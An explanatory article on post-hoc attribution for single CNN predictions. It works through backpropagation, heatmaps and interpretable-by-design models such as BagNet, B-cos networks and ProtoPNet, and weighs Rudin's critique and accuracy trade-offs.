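# Post-hoc explanation of single CNN predictions and its generality across architectures

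## How a trained image classifier reaches one prediction

A post-hoc explanation is an account of one prediction, produced after a neural network has been trained and without changing the network. Many of the best-known methods come from work on image classifiers, particularly convolutional neural networks (CNNs), long the standard design in computer vision. These methods usually produce a coloured map, laid over the input image, that shows which parts contributed most to the prediction.

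*Model Interpretation for Pretrained Deep Learning Models*, a tutorial for the open-source Python library Captum, contains a typical example. ResNet-18, a CNN with 18 layers of weights, receives a photograph of a swan. Its top prediction among a thousand classes is "goose", with a probability of 0.457. An attribution method addresses the question of which parts of the image led to this prediction by giving every input feature a number, called its relevance score. Before looking at how these methods compute their scores, it helps to know how the network computes its prediction.

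### From pixels to class scores

A digital colour photograph is an array of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. In the common 8-bit format, each number runs from 0 to 255 (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). The tutorial's code shrinks the swan photograph and cuts out a central square of 224 × 224 pixels, so the network's input is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The code then scales each value to between 0 and 1, subtracts a fixed average for that colour and divides by a fixed spread. For red, the average is 0.485 and the spread 0.229, so the strongest red becomes about 2.25 and a complete absence of red about −2.12. Setting a pixel to zero to "remove" it therefore turns it a middling grey, not black.

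The first layer is a convolution. It slides a filter, which is a small grid of weights, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. For example, a 3 × 3 filter might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. Over a patch that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, the sum is 3. Over a uniform patch it is 0, and over a patch that is bright on the left and dark on the right it is −3. The sums from all positions form a new grid, called a feature map, which in this case has large values wherever the image brightens from left to right. In a real network, training sets the weights, and the layer uses the same weights at every position.

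A ReLU (rectified linear unit) usually follows a convolution. It replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so in the example the −3 becomes 0 and the 3 stays 3. Pooling then shrinks the map by keeping either the largest value in each small window (max pooling) or the mean (average pooling). Later convolutions use filters that extend through all the feature maps of the previous layer. Because these convolutions work on feature maps instead of pixels, a single value deep in the network depends on a wide area of the photograph.

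*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet family and specified the size of every stage. The sequence for ResNet-18 is as follows.

| Stage | Height × width | Channels (feature maps) |
|---|---|---|
| Input photograph | 224 × 224 | 3 |
| First convolution, 7 × 7 filters | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| Max pooling, then four convolutions | 56 × 56 | 64 |
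| Four convolutions | 28 × 28 | 128 |
| Four convolutions | 14 × 14 | 256 |
| Four convolutions | 7 × 7 | 512 |
| Average pooling over the whole map | 1 × 1 | 512 |
| Linear layer | none | 1,000 class scores |

The maps lose spatial detail and gain channels through the network. By the last convolution, only 7 × 7 positions remain, one for every 32 × 32 block of the input grid. Average pooling then removes these positions, so the final layer receives only a list of 512 numbers.

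Practitioners divide such a network into a backbone, which extracts features, and a head, which turns the features into an answer. In the Stanford lectures of Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), convolution and pooling extract features while respecting the two-dimensional structure of the image, and fully connected layers at the end predict the scores. ResNet-18's head is a single linear layer with 512 × 1,000 weights and 1,000 added constants. Its backbone is far larger. Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026) count 11.2 million parameters in it in *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?*. One backbone can serve several heads. Lin and colleagues attach two to each backbone they compare, one to mark which pixels belong to a tree and one to estimate how far away the tree is.

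For each class the head multiplies the 512 features by that class's weights, adds the products and adds a constant. The result is a logit, the raw score for the class, which can be any positive or negative number. Softmax converts the thousand logits s₁ to s₁₀₀₀ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s₁₀₀₀))

The probabilities are all positive and sum to one, so the swan photograph's 0.457 for "goose" leaves 0.543 for the other 999 classes together. Since every logit appears in the denominator, a class's probability can rise while its own logit stays the same. If two classes have logits 2 and 1, the first has probability 0.73. If the second logit falls to 0, the first class's probability rises to 0.88.

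For this reason, the target output, the single number that an attribution method explains, is usually a logit and not a probability. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) searched for artificial images that would maximise a class's score. They used the logit because a search on the probability could succeed just by lowering the scores of other classes. When they tried the probability, the images were less clear. The Captum tutorial also uses the logit for attribution. Its code applies softmax to report the 0.457, but passes the attribution methods the network without softmax.

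### What stays fixed

The tutorial's ResNet-18 is pre-trained, meaning that the user downloads weights from an earlier training run. Kaiming He and colleagues trained their networks on 1.28 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes, adjusting the weights after every batch of 256 images to reduce the error. The weights stop changing when training ends, and freezing a network means holding them at those values.

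With the weights frozen, the network is a fixed function of its input. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) write this function as f, which takes a list of d features and returns one real number. For the swan photograph, d is 150,528 and the number is the logit for "goose". Darkening a pixel, blurring the beak or submitting another photograph changes the input but not the function.

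Freezing can also apply to the backbone alone. *Open Horizons* (2025) freezes three pre-trained backbones and uses only the features they return, such as the 2,048 numbers per image from ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18. If a user adds a new head to such a backbone, the classifier as a whole is not frozen until the head is trained and fixed. An explanation of a class score needs both parts to be finished because the logit depends on both.

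### The gradient and how backpropagation computes it

Many attribution methods use the gradient to measure how the logit would respond to a slight change in each pixel. The gradient is a list with one entry per input number, each giving the rate at which the output changes when only that number changes slightly. *An Exercise in Backpropagation* (Nerrise, 2026), a Stanford course handout, presents the gradient in its more familiar role in training, where the output is the error and the inputs are the weights. In an explanation, the weights are fixed, and the gradient is that of a logit with respect to the pixels.

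A network with two input pixels is enough to show the calculation. Let x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, and let the frozen weights define two intermediate units and a logit s:

h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂) = ReLU(1) = 1

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) = ReLU(−3) = 0

s = 2h₁ + 5h₂ = 2

This is the forward pass. The backward pass starts at the logit and works towards the pixels, and at every step it multiplies two quantities, which Johnson (2022) labels in lecture slides as the upstream gradient (what has arrived from the output so far) and the local gradient (the derivative of the present step). The logit changes by 2 for each unit of h₁ and by 5 for each unit of h₂. At the first ReLU the input was positive, so the 2 passes through unchanged. At the second the input was negative, a small change there has no effect, and the 5 becomes 0. What remains is to multiply by the weights of the first layer:

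∂s/∂x₁ = 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6

∂s/∂x₂ = 2 × (−1) + 0 × (−2) = −2

One can check the gradient by hand. Raising x₁ from 1 to 1.1 raises the logit from 2 to 2.6, six times the change in the pixel. Raising x₂ from 2 to 2.1 lowers the logit from 2 to 1.8. But the gradient is only accurate near the original input. If x₂ rises to 4, extrapolating from the gradient gives a logit of −2, but the actual logit is 0 because the first ReLU switches off along the way.

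Backpropagation applies this procedure to the full network. Simonyan and colleagues give the rules for a CNN's layers. A convolution's backward step is another convolution with the filter flipped. A ReLU passes the gradient on wherever its input was positive and blocks it elsewhere, and max pooling sends the whole gradient to the position that held the maximum. One forward and one backward pass yield all 150,528 derivatives. Changing each pixel value slightly, one at a time, would take 150,528 further forward passes to get roughly the same derivatives.

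### Residual connections, batch normalisation and the vision transformer

ResNet is named for its residual connections, each of which carries the input x of a few layers around them and adds it to their output. The block therefore computes y = F(x) + x, and its layers only have to learn F(x), the difference between the block's output and its input. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced these connections because very deep CNNs had become harder to train. Without them, their 34-layer network made more errors on ImageNet than their 18-layer one (28.5 per cent against 27.9). With them, the 34-layer network did better than the 18-layer one, with an error rate of 25.0 per cent. In the backward pass, the gradient reaches x both through the layers and directly along the connection.

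*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced a layer that rescales activations, the intermediate values inside the network. ResNet has one after every convolution. During training, the layer subtracts the mean of the current batch of images, divides by the batch's standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. The output for one image therefore depends on the other images in its batch, so during training the network is not a function of a single input. After training, fixed averages from the training data replace the batch statistics, and the layer simply multiplies by one constant and adds another. In the Captum tutorial, a command that puts the model into "eval" mode makes this switch.

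The vision transformer, described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), does not use the convolutional design. It cuts the image into square patches. At 16 × 16 pixels per patch, a 224 × 224 image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A linear layer turns each patch into a vector, or token, and the model adds a learned position embedding, its only record of where the patch came from. The model also puts a class token, which corresponds to no part of the image, at the front of the sequence. The tokens then go through a stack of blocks (12 in the base-sized model), and the head computes the logits from the final state of the class token alone.

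Within each block, self-attention mixes the tokens. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from every token, using weight matrices learned in training. For each token, it compares the query with the keys of all tokens, uses softmax to convert the results into positive weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. A small two-layer network then processes each token separately. The matrices stay fixed after training, but the model computes new attention weights for each image, whereas a convolutional filter applies the same weights to every image. Self-attention also connects distant patches from the first block onwards, while a CNN builds up from neighbouring pixels. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that their transformers scored a few percentage points below comparable ResNets when trained on ImageNet alone, but matched or beat the best CNNs after training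 on 14 million to 300 million images.

Transformers have since become the usual backbone, especially in models that combine images with language, but CNNs remain close behind on ordinary classification. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) report in *ViT-5* that their base-sized transformer reaches 84.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.8 per cent for ConvNeXt-B, a modern CNN of nearly the same size. CNNs can outperform transformers when there is little data and no pre-training. Lin and colleagues trained 64 backbones from scratch on rendered forest scenes, and convolutional and hybrid designs took most of the top places, while three of the four plain transformers failed to learn the task.

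### Reading a heatmap

Whatever the architecture, an attribution method that works on pixels returns an array of relevance scores, which a heatmap displays as an image. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) shows a heatmap for a photograph that a network classified as "boat", with high-relevance pixels in red. When scores can be positive or negative, a common convention shows positive scores, which count towards the target output, in red and negative scores, which count against it, in blue. Samek and colleagues use the same colours for a prediction from non-image data, the strength of a concrete sample, with a red or blue bar for each of eight input features.

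Captum's heatmaps of the swan darken from white as the score rises. Several of the maps omit negative scores, so a blank area in them may contain scores near zero or strongly negative ones. According to the tutorial, one map shows that the upper part of the bird, especially the beak, mattered most for "goose". The map gives only a location, so it does not distinguish between the beak's colour, its outline and its position relative to the head.

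The heatmap also depends on choices made after the scores are computed. A colour image has three scores per pixel, which the software has to merge. Montavon and colleagues add them, Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest magnitude, and an example in the documentation of Zennit, another software library, adds their absolute values. A pixel with scores of 3, −2 and −1 would get 0 by the first rule, 3 by the second and 6 by the third. The colour scale also matters. Captum's code fits it to each map's scores, so equally dark patches in two heatmaps may represent different scores.

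Some heatmaps are much coarser than the photograph beneath them. PyTorch's *Model Understanding with Captum* (2021) explains why ResNet-18 classifies a photograph as a cat. One of its heatmaps comes from a late convolutional layer with only 14 × 14 positions. The code enlarges this heatmap to 224 × 224 for display, so each score covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels, and the border of a coloured region may not follow the cat's outline.

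Each heatmap is also computed for one target output. The user chooses the class, which need not be the one the network ranked first. The same photograph and frozen weights give a separate heatmap for each of the thousand logits.

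## Explaining a finished network or building an interpretable one

The swan heatmaps are post-hoc explanations of a ResNet-18 trained only to classify. According to Montavon and colleagues, such explanations aim to express a model's predictions in terms that people can readily interpret, such as the input variables. The alternative is to build interpretability into the model's structure, so that its own computation can serve as the explanation. Such models are called interpretable-by-design or inherently interpretable.

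### What a post-hoc account covers

Montavon and colleagues distinguish between interpretation and explanation, which are often used as synonyms. An interpretation maps an abstract concept, such as a predicted class, into a domain that people can make sense of, such as images or text, but not the vectors that represent words inside a language model. An explanation is the collection of features in that domain that contributed to the decision on one example. An artificial image that maximises the logit for "goose" is therefore an interpretation, since it concerns the class rather than a particular photograph, while the heatmap over the swan is an explanation of a single prediction.

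Montavon and colleagues aim for a functional understanding, which characterises how the model's output relates to its input. A mechanistic understanding would cover the model's inner workings and internal representations. Some of their methods use every weight and activation in the network to compute the scores, but the scores still only describe how the pixels relate to the logit. They do not show, for example, which filters respond to a beak.

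In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) similarly distinguishes transparency from post-hoc explanation, and divides transparency into three levels. A model is simulatable if a person could work through its whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency means understanding the training procedure, for example being able to prove that it will converge to a unique solution. ResNet-18, with its 11 million parameters, has none of these properties. But Lipton denies that simpler kinds of model have them automatically, because a linear model with thousands of inputs or a very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

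Lipton thinks post-hoc explanations can be useful even though they often do not reveal how a model works. People also explain their decisions, perhaps by a process quite separate from the one that produced them. But he warns against reading too much into post-hoc explanations. Changing a single pixel may produce a very different gradient heatmap, and developers who tune explanations until users like them may end up, deliberately or not, with explanations that are plausible but misleading.

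### How by-design models work

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 that classifies an image from small patches and ignores their arrangement. The network computes 2,048 features from each patch, which measures 9, 17 or 33 pixels on a side depending on the version. A linear classifier turns each patch's features into a score for every class, and these scores form one heatmap per class. The logit for a class is the average of its heatmap. If an image had only four patches, with scores of 9, 3, 0 and −4 for "goose", the logit would be 2, and the first patch would contribute 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25.

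The heatmap is thus a step in the classification, and a user only has to read it off. An ordinary ResNet almost allows this. Its average pooling and its head are both linear, so one can apply the head before the pooling and obtain class evidence at each of the 7 × 7 positions. But every position depends on a wide area of the photograph, so evidence at the beak's position may come from elsewhere in the image. BagNet avoids this by replacing many of the 3 × 3 convolutions with 1 × 1 convolutions, which do not mix neighbouring positions, so each final feature depends only on its own patch.

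This design let Brendel and Bethge see that BagNet often recognises a tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers in the training photographs hold up their catch. The design also prevents BagNet from checking how parts fit together, so five unconnected wheels would provide more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. BagNet still processes each patch with a deep network, and Brendel and Bethge claim interpretability only for how it combines evidence across patches. It is also slower than ResNet-50, processing about 155 images per second against 570.

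B-cos networks, from Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, use the whole image and change the arithmetic of each unit instead. A B-cos unit takes the usual weighted sum of its inputs x, but it first scales the weights to length 1, written ŵ, and then shrinks the result according to the angle θ between weights and input:

output = |cos θ|^(B−1) × (ŵ · x)

Here B is a number the designer chooses, often 2. For an input of (3, 4), which has length 5, weights of (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5, the largest possible. Weights of (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.6 with the input. An ordinary unit would return 3, while a B-cos unit with B = 2 returns 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

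For a given input, the cosine factor is a fixed number, so the second unit effectively applies the weights (0.6, 0) to that input. A whole layer acts as a matrix whose entries depend on the input. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives a single matrix W(x), and the logits are exactly W(x)x. To explain "goose", one takes the row of W(x) for that class and multiplies each entry by the corresponding pixel value, which gives products that add up to the logit.

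A standard ReLU network reduces to a linear form in almost the same way. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) point out in *B-cosification* that its output for a given input is W(x)x + b(x), where W(x) is the gradient. But b(x), the combined effect of the network's biases (its added constants), can't be attributed to any pixel, and the rows of W(x) are hard to interpret. B-cos networks therefore drop the biases and rely on training to make the rows readable. A unit reaches its maximum only when its weights line up with its input, and the training objective rewards a large logit for the correct class, so training turns the weights towards patterns typical of that class. *COMIX* (2025), which presents a newer prototype-based model, describes this alignment as a key objective of B-cos training and no longer a by-product.

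The conversion also changes the training loss and the input. The loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The input has six colour channels, the usual three and their complements, because a black pixel encoded as three zeros could never contribute to a logit. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extended the design to transformers. Self-attention fits easily because it is a weighted sum once the attention weights are known. But position embeddings add to the logit without belonging to any pixel, so the pixel contributions in a B-cos transformer do not add up to the full logit.

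ProtoPNet compares parts of the image with examples. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, trained it to tell apart 200 species of bird, with ten prototypes for each. A CNN turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors. Each prototype is a vector of the same kind, and the network measures its distance d from the vector at each of the 49 positions. It converts each distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant, and keeps the highest value for each prototype. A linear layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the 2,000 similarities. For one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the similarity to a prototype of that species' head was 3.954, compared with 1.447 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

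Training ProtoPNet has three stages. Chen and colleagues first train the CNN and the prototypes together, using extra loss terms that pull the features of each image towards a prototype of its own class and away from those of other classes. They then replace each prototype with the nearest feature vector from a training image of its class, so that every prototype has a picture the user can look at. Last, they adjust the final layer. The user can then see which training patches the network matched, where in the new image it matched them, and how much each match counted. ProtoPNet computes its prediction from these comparisons, whereas a related post-hoc method described by Lipton takes an ordinary trained network and shows the training images with the most similar hidden activations beside its prediction.

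A concept bottleneck model first predicts values for a list of named concepts, which for birds might include "grey crown" and "forked tail". It then computes the class scores from those values alone, often with a single linear layer. A user can inspect the concepts and their weights, and can correct a concept's value by hand to see whether the class changes. In the basic version, the training images need labels for the concepts as well as the classes. An ordinary deep network still predicts the concepts from the pixels, so a user who doubts the value for "grey crown" would need an attribution method to examine it.

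### Must a separate explanation be wrong?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that models that are interpretable by design should replace post-hoc explanation wherever the stakes are high. "Explanations must be wrong", Rudin writes, because an explanation is a separate model that is meant to replicate most of the black box's behaviour but must differ from it somewhere. If the two matched completely, the explanation would equal the original, and nobody would need the original. A user who knows that the two agree in 90 per cent of cases, but not in which ones, has reason to distrust both.

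Matching outputs would not be enough either, because the second model may use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history, in which case the linear model was wrong about how COMPAS calculates the score, even where it predicted the score well.

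The argument applies directly to methods that fit a second model. Lipton describes one by Ribeiro and colleagues, which trains a sparse linear model to imitate the network around a single input. The argument applies less easily to relevance scores that decompose the network's own computation. Montavon and colleagues show that for a ReLU network without biases, multiplying each feature's value by its gradient gives scores that sum exactly to the output. The two-pixel network used earlier to demonstrate backpropagation is of this type, and its scores of 6 × 1 = 6 and −2 × 2 = −4 sum to its logit of 2.

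This calculation uses only the original model, so there is no second model that could disagree with it. Rudin's dilemma assumes that an explanation covers the whole function. An explanation of one prediction can be exact at that input without describing the rest of the function, so it need not equal the original model.

Still, a correct total does not make the scores a good explanation. Scores of 1 and 1 would also add up to 2, so the total is no reason to prefer 6 and −4. Propagation methods, which pass the output backward layer by layer, can preserve the total while dividing it differently. You also can't tell from the scores that one hidden unit was inactive, or that the other would switch off if the second pixel rose to 3. Most real networks have biases, which can make the total differ from the logit. If the example had a constant of 1 added to its logit, the logit would be 3 and the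 scores would still total 2.

Rudin also objects that even a correct explanation may leave out too much, and this objection therefore still holds. For example, Rudin shows a photograph of a husky whose heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Printing only the map for the correct class hides this problem. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) adds the empirical objection that the faithfulness of importance scores has varied with the task and the model, which weakens the claim that post-hoc methods are general.

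Lipton observes that post-hoc methods have the advantage of working on opaque models without any loss of predictive performance. If transparent models predict less well, insisting on them to win doctors' trust might hinder the longer-term goal of better health care. Rudin considers this trade-off between transparency and accuracy largely a myth. On data from Broward County in Florida, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin also argues that a finite dataset usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and that a large enough collection of them probably includes one that people can understand. An accurate, interpretable model is therefore likely in many fields but not guaranteed, and Rudin concedes that finding one can be computationally hard.

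### Where by-design explanations mislead

Rudin also assumes that an interpretable model's own explanation is faithful to what it computes. ProtoPNet's explanation does match the arithmetic behind its decisions. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype models, lists three reasons people consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its last layer is a simple linear model, its decision rests only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The third reason is the weak one, because the network measures similarity between feature vectors, not between the pictures the user compares. Brendel and Bethge had already objected that two images with similar vectors need not share anything a person would recognise.

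*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tests this gap in two experiments, one with specially crafted noise and the other with JPEG compression artefacts. Both could distort ProtoPNet's comparisons and produce incoherent decisions. In such cases the network did use the similarity score it reports, but "this looks like that" is false to a human reader. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) addresses the same difficulty by applying a post-hoc explanation method to the learned prototypes of a model that was designed to be interpretable.

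B-cos networks can fail in a different way. Böhle, Singh and colleagues found that some of theirs, including a ResNet-18, had learned to draw large positive contributions from the edges of the image for every class. The networks then apparently used the object to push down the logits of the wrong classes. The heatmaps showed this accurately, but a user who asked why the network predicted a particular animal got a bright strip along the image border. Changing the training targets, so that the network no longer had to push the wrong classes' logits far below zero, moved the contributions back onto the objects.

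### The cost in accuracy

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) lists ImageNet accuracies of 76.1 per cent for the standard ResNet-50, 75.9 per cent for the B-cos ResNet-50, and 64.2 per cent for BagNet-33, the version of BagNet with 33-pixel patches. (Brendel and Bethge report 87.6 per cent for BagNet-33, but they count a prediction as correct if the right class is among the top five.) The two interpretable networks are thus 0.2 and 11.9 percentage points less accurate than the standard one. Some of BagNet's deficit probably comes from its training, since it gained 4.2 points when Hesse and colleagues trained it further on images with occasional missing patches, while ResNet-50 gained only 0.8.

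ResNet-50 is a favourable case for B-cos networks. Böhle, Singh and colleagues report an accuracy loss of 5.0 points for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a small modern CNN, and 10.3 points for the smallest vision transformer, although the larger transformers lost less than one point. They expect the ConvNeXt gap to narrow with better tuning, because other researchers had optimised the training recipe specifically for the standard version. Much of the accuracy loss seems to come from removing biases, since an ordinary ResNet-50 trained without them scored 2.4 points below the B-cos network. In image classification, the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that Rudin calls a "myth" therefore appears in some designs and architectures but not others. Hesse and colleagues found that the more accurate models they tested tended to have lower measured attribution quality.

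### Converting a trained network

Training a large model from scratch can cost millions of dollars, so many users cannot afford to train one that is interpretable by design. Arya and colleagues therefore start from a network that someone else has trained and convert it in two steps.

They first rewrite the network as a B-cos network with B = 1, which is an ordinary network in different notation. The first layer must now accept six colour channels, so they halve each original weight and give the complementary channel the halved weight with its sign reversed. For example, a weight of 0.4 on a normalised red value of 2 contributes 0.8 before the change, and the two channels together contribute 0.2 × 2 + (−0.2) × (−2) = 0.8 after it. The ReLUs and biases stay, and every prediction remains the same. Users can now view W(x) in colour, but it is no easier to interpret.

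In the second step, they set B to 2, set all the biases to zero and train the network further to recover its accuracy. In a test on ResNet-18, the share of positive relevance that fell on the correct picture in a grid of several rose from 21.4 to 87.6 per cent. The converted networks needed on average about a fifth of the training time to match B-cos networks trained from scratch. Arya and colleagues report these ImageNet accuracies, in per cent:

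| Network | Original | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 68.7 | 71.5 |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9 | 75.9 | 77.3 |
| Smallest vision transformer | 70.3 | 60.0 | 69.3 |
| Largest vision transformer | 75.8 | 75.1 | 75.5 |

Some converted networks were more accurate than their originals, but they also had more training. When Hesse and colleagues trained the ordinary ResNet-50 further, it reached 76.9 per cent accuracy, slightly above the converted one. The newer ResNet-50 weights come from longer training with more varied images, and converting that version lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

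The first step is fully post-hoc because the network still computes the same function, so a heatmap explains the original network's prediction. The second step is by-design because it produces a different network, and the heatmap explains that network instead. Suppose a hospital wants to know why its ResNet flagged a scan last week. The converted network might flag the same scan because of other pixels, or not flag it at all, so its heatmap cannot establish why the ResNet flagged it. The hospital could use the converted network for future scans, but that would mean replacing the model.

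Post-hoc and by-design explanations can be calculated in the same way. Böhle and colleagues say that they too use a form of backpropagation, but that they differ in having optimised the network for it. By that test, a network is also interpretable by design if its developers keep a standard architecture but add a training penalty that makes its heatmaps smoother, a practice Arya and colleagues describe. Post-hoc methods can still explain any of these networks. Böhle, Singh and colleagues ran several such methods on their B-cos networks and compared the results with the built-in explanations.

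## Why a fixed network and a single input make a general approach

B-cos networks and ProtoPNet each need their own architecture and training. A post-hoc explanation needs neither, so researchers often present it as a general approach. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, for example, proposed a procedure for explaining the decisions of "any classification method". The argument for generality runs as follows:

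1. After training, and once the user has chosen one output, any classifier is a function f that turns d input features into a single number.
2. An explanation of one prediction gives each feature of an input x a score for its part in f(x).
3. Asking for these scores therefore requires only f and x.
4. One can specify f and x without mentioning layers, filters or attention.
5. So the request makes sense for every architecture.

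The conclusion covers only the request, not whether one procedure can answer it for every f, or answer it equally well. Similarly, one can ask for the lowest point of any curve, but following the slope downhill doesn't help on a curve made of flat steps. Step 2 also doesn't specify how to measure a feature's "part" in f(x), and different definitions give different scores.

### Four meanings of "general"

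A method may be general in that it works for any architecture. Baehrens and colleagues tried theirs on three classifiers, none of them a neural network. A k-nearest-neighbours classifier identified irises from the labels of the most similar flowers in the training data. A support vector machine, which learns a boundary between classes, separated handwritten twos from eights. A Gaussian process, which returns probabilities, predicted whether chemical compounds cause mutations.

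"General" can also mean that a method works with any existing weights, without retraining or loss of accuracy. The second step of Arya and colleagues' B-cos conversion doesn't meet this definition because it trains the network further. The weights also don't have to be good. Baehrens and colleagues point out that their method explains why a classifier chose a label even if it is often wrong.

The method is also general in that it suits any task whose output is a single number. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, explained networks that play Atari video games, where the number is the long-term reward the network predicts for an action. In Pinball, the heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. The network had learned to nudge the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely.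 In some other tasks, the user must first reduce the output to one number. For example, the tree-marking heads that Lin and colleagues trained return a value for every pixel, so a user would have to pick one pixel or add up the values in a region.

Finally, a method may accept any input whose features a person can understand. The Gaussian process received each compound as counts of 142 molecular substructures, and a chemist can interpret a score for each substructure. The arithmetic would also work on what Montavon and colleagues call undocumented input features, but nobody could interpret the result.

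### Why one input is easier to explain than a whole model

Some photographs of ships show sails, and others a wheelhouse or a prominent bow. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a network relied on different parts in different photographs. Montavon and colleagues give a more general reason why a class is hard to summarise. The inputs that a network assigns to it may form several separate groups or one long region, so no single prototype represents them all. Searching for a prototype near a particular photograph, by penalising distance from it, becomes uninformative as the penalty grows, because the search returns the photograph itself. Montavon and colleagues therefore ask instead which features of the photograph make it representative of the class.

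An explanation of the whole model can also hide exceptions by averaging over them. Baehrens and colleagues trained their Gaussian process on 2,000 compounds and computed the gradient of the predicted probability for 4,512 others. Nine of ten substructures known to make compounds mutagenic had mostly positive gradients, including the epoxide group. But in steroids, almost all the gradients for epoxide were slightly negative. Toxicologists already knew that epoxides do not make steroids mutagenic, but a single score for epoxide across all compounds would have hidden this exception.

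For ReLU networks, there is also a mathematical reason to look at one input. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so it is exactly affine, meaning linear apart from an added constant:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + c

The weights in this formula are the gradient, as in Arya and colleagues' version. Max pooling also fits this description, as long as the same positions hold the maxima. For the two-pixel network from the earlier backpropagation example, the formula is s = 6x₁ − 2x₂, and it holds for every input where 3x₁ > x₂ and x₁ < 2x₂.

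Reading off the formula may not be enough to explain the prediction, because measuring a feature's importance can take the input outside the region where the formula holds. If a user sets the second pixel to 0 and leaves the first at 1, the formula gives a logit of 6, but the actual logit is 11 because the second hidden unit switches on when x₂ falls below 0.5.

Other architectures may have no regions where the logit is linear in the input. The softmax in a vision transformer's attention layers makes the logit curve as the input changes, so the gradient only approximates the change in the logit, even for small input changes.

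The neighbourhood of an input can also be uninformative. Baehrens and colleagues describe a cluster of points from one class that lies between two clusters of another. At the centre of the middle cluster, the class probability peaks, so the gradient is zero, although moving far enough left or right would change the class. The second derivatives show that the horizontal direction matters, but not whether left or right matters more. If the probability is flat around the input, even the second derivatives are zero, and this approach gives no meaningful explanation.

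### What each method needs from the network

Architecture matters again when the scores are computed. Each method needs one of three levels of access to the network, and each level has its own conditions.

| Access | What the user must be able to do | What the network must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Submit altered inputs and read the target output | Nothing about its structure, but its response to altered inputs must be meaningful |
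| Gradients | Differentiate the target output with respect to the input | The output must have a derivative at almost every input and must not be flat around x |
| Internal layers | Read weights and activations, and pass scores back through each layer | Every type of layer must have a suitable backward rule |

A method that uses only a model's outputs can explain a classifier that runs on another company's server. It can also explain a decision tree, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere because its output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold. Such methods usually require many extra forward passes and a decision about what to put in place of a missing feature.

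Robnik-Šikonja (2018) groups gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation as methods that exploit the internal workings of a particular kind of model. However, standard software can differentiate a new type of layer automatically, while relevance propagation requires someone to choose a rule for that layer. Some methods also depend on a particular kind of layer. For example, PyTorch's coarse cat heatmap came from a convolutional layer, and a network without a spatial grid has no equivalent.

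### From arbitrary classifiers to CNNs

Researchers explained single predictions of arbitrary classifiers before this work focused mainly on CNNs. Baehrens and colleagues describe two methods from 2008, one by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko and the other by Štrumbelj and Kononenko. Both methods leave features out and measure how the prediction changes, and both could explain predictions from nearest-neighbour classifiers, support vector machines and neural networks.

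Retraining a model without a feature shows what it would predict without that feature, but every combination of interest requires a new model. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed substituting neutral values for the feature instead, which leaves the original model unchanged. Štrumbelj and Kononenko proposed comparing predictions for every subset of features to capture how features interact. The iris data have four features and therefore 16 subsets. Twenty features have more than a million, so the full calculation is impossible for a photograph with 150,528 input numbers.

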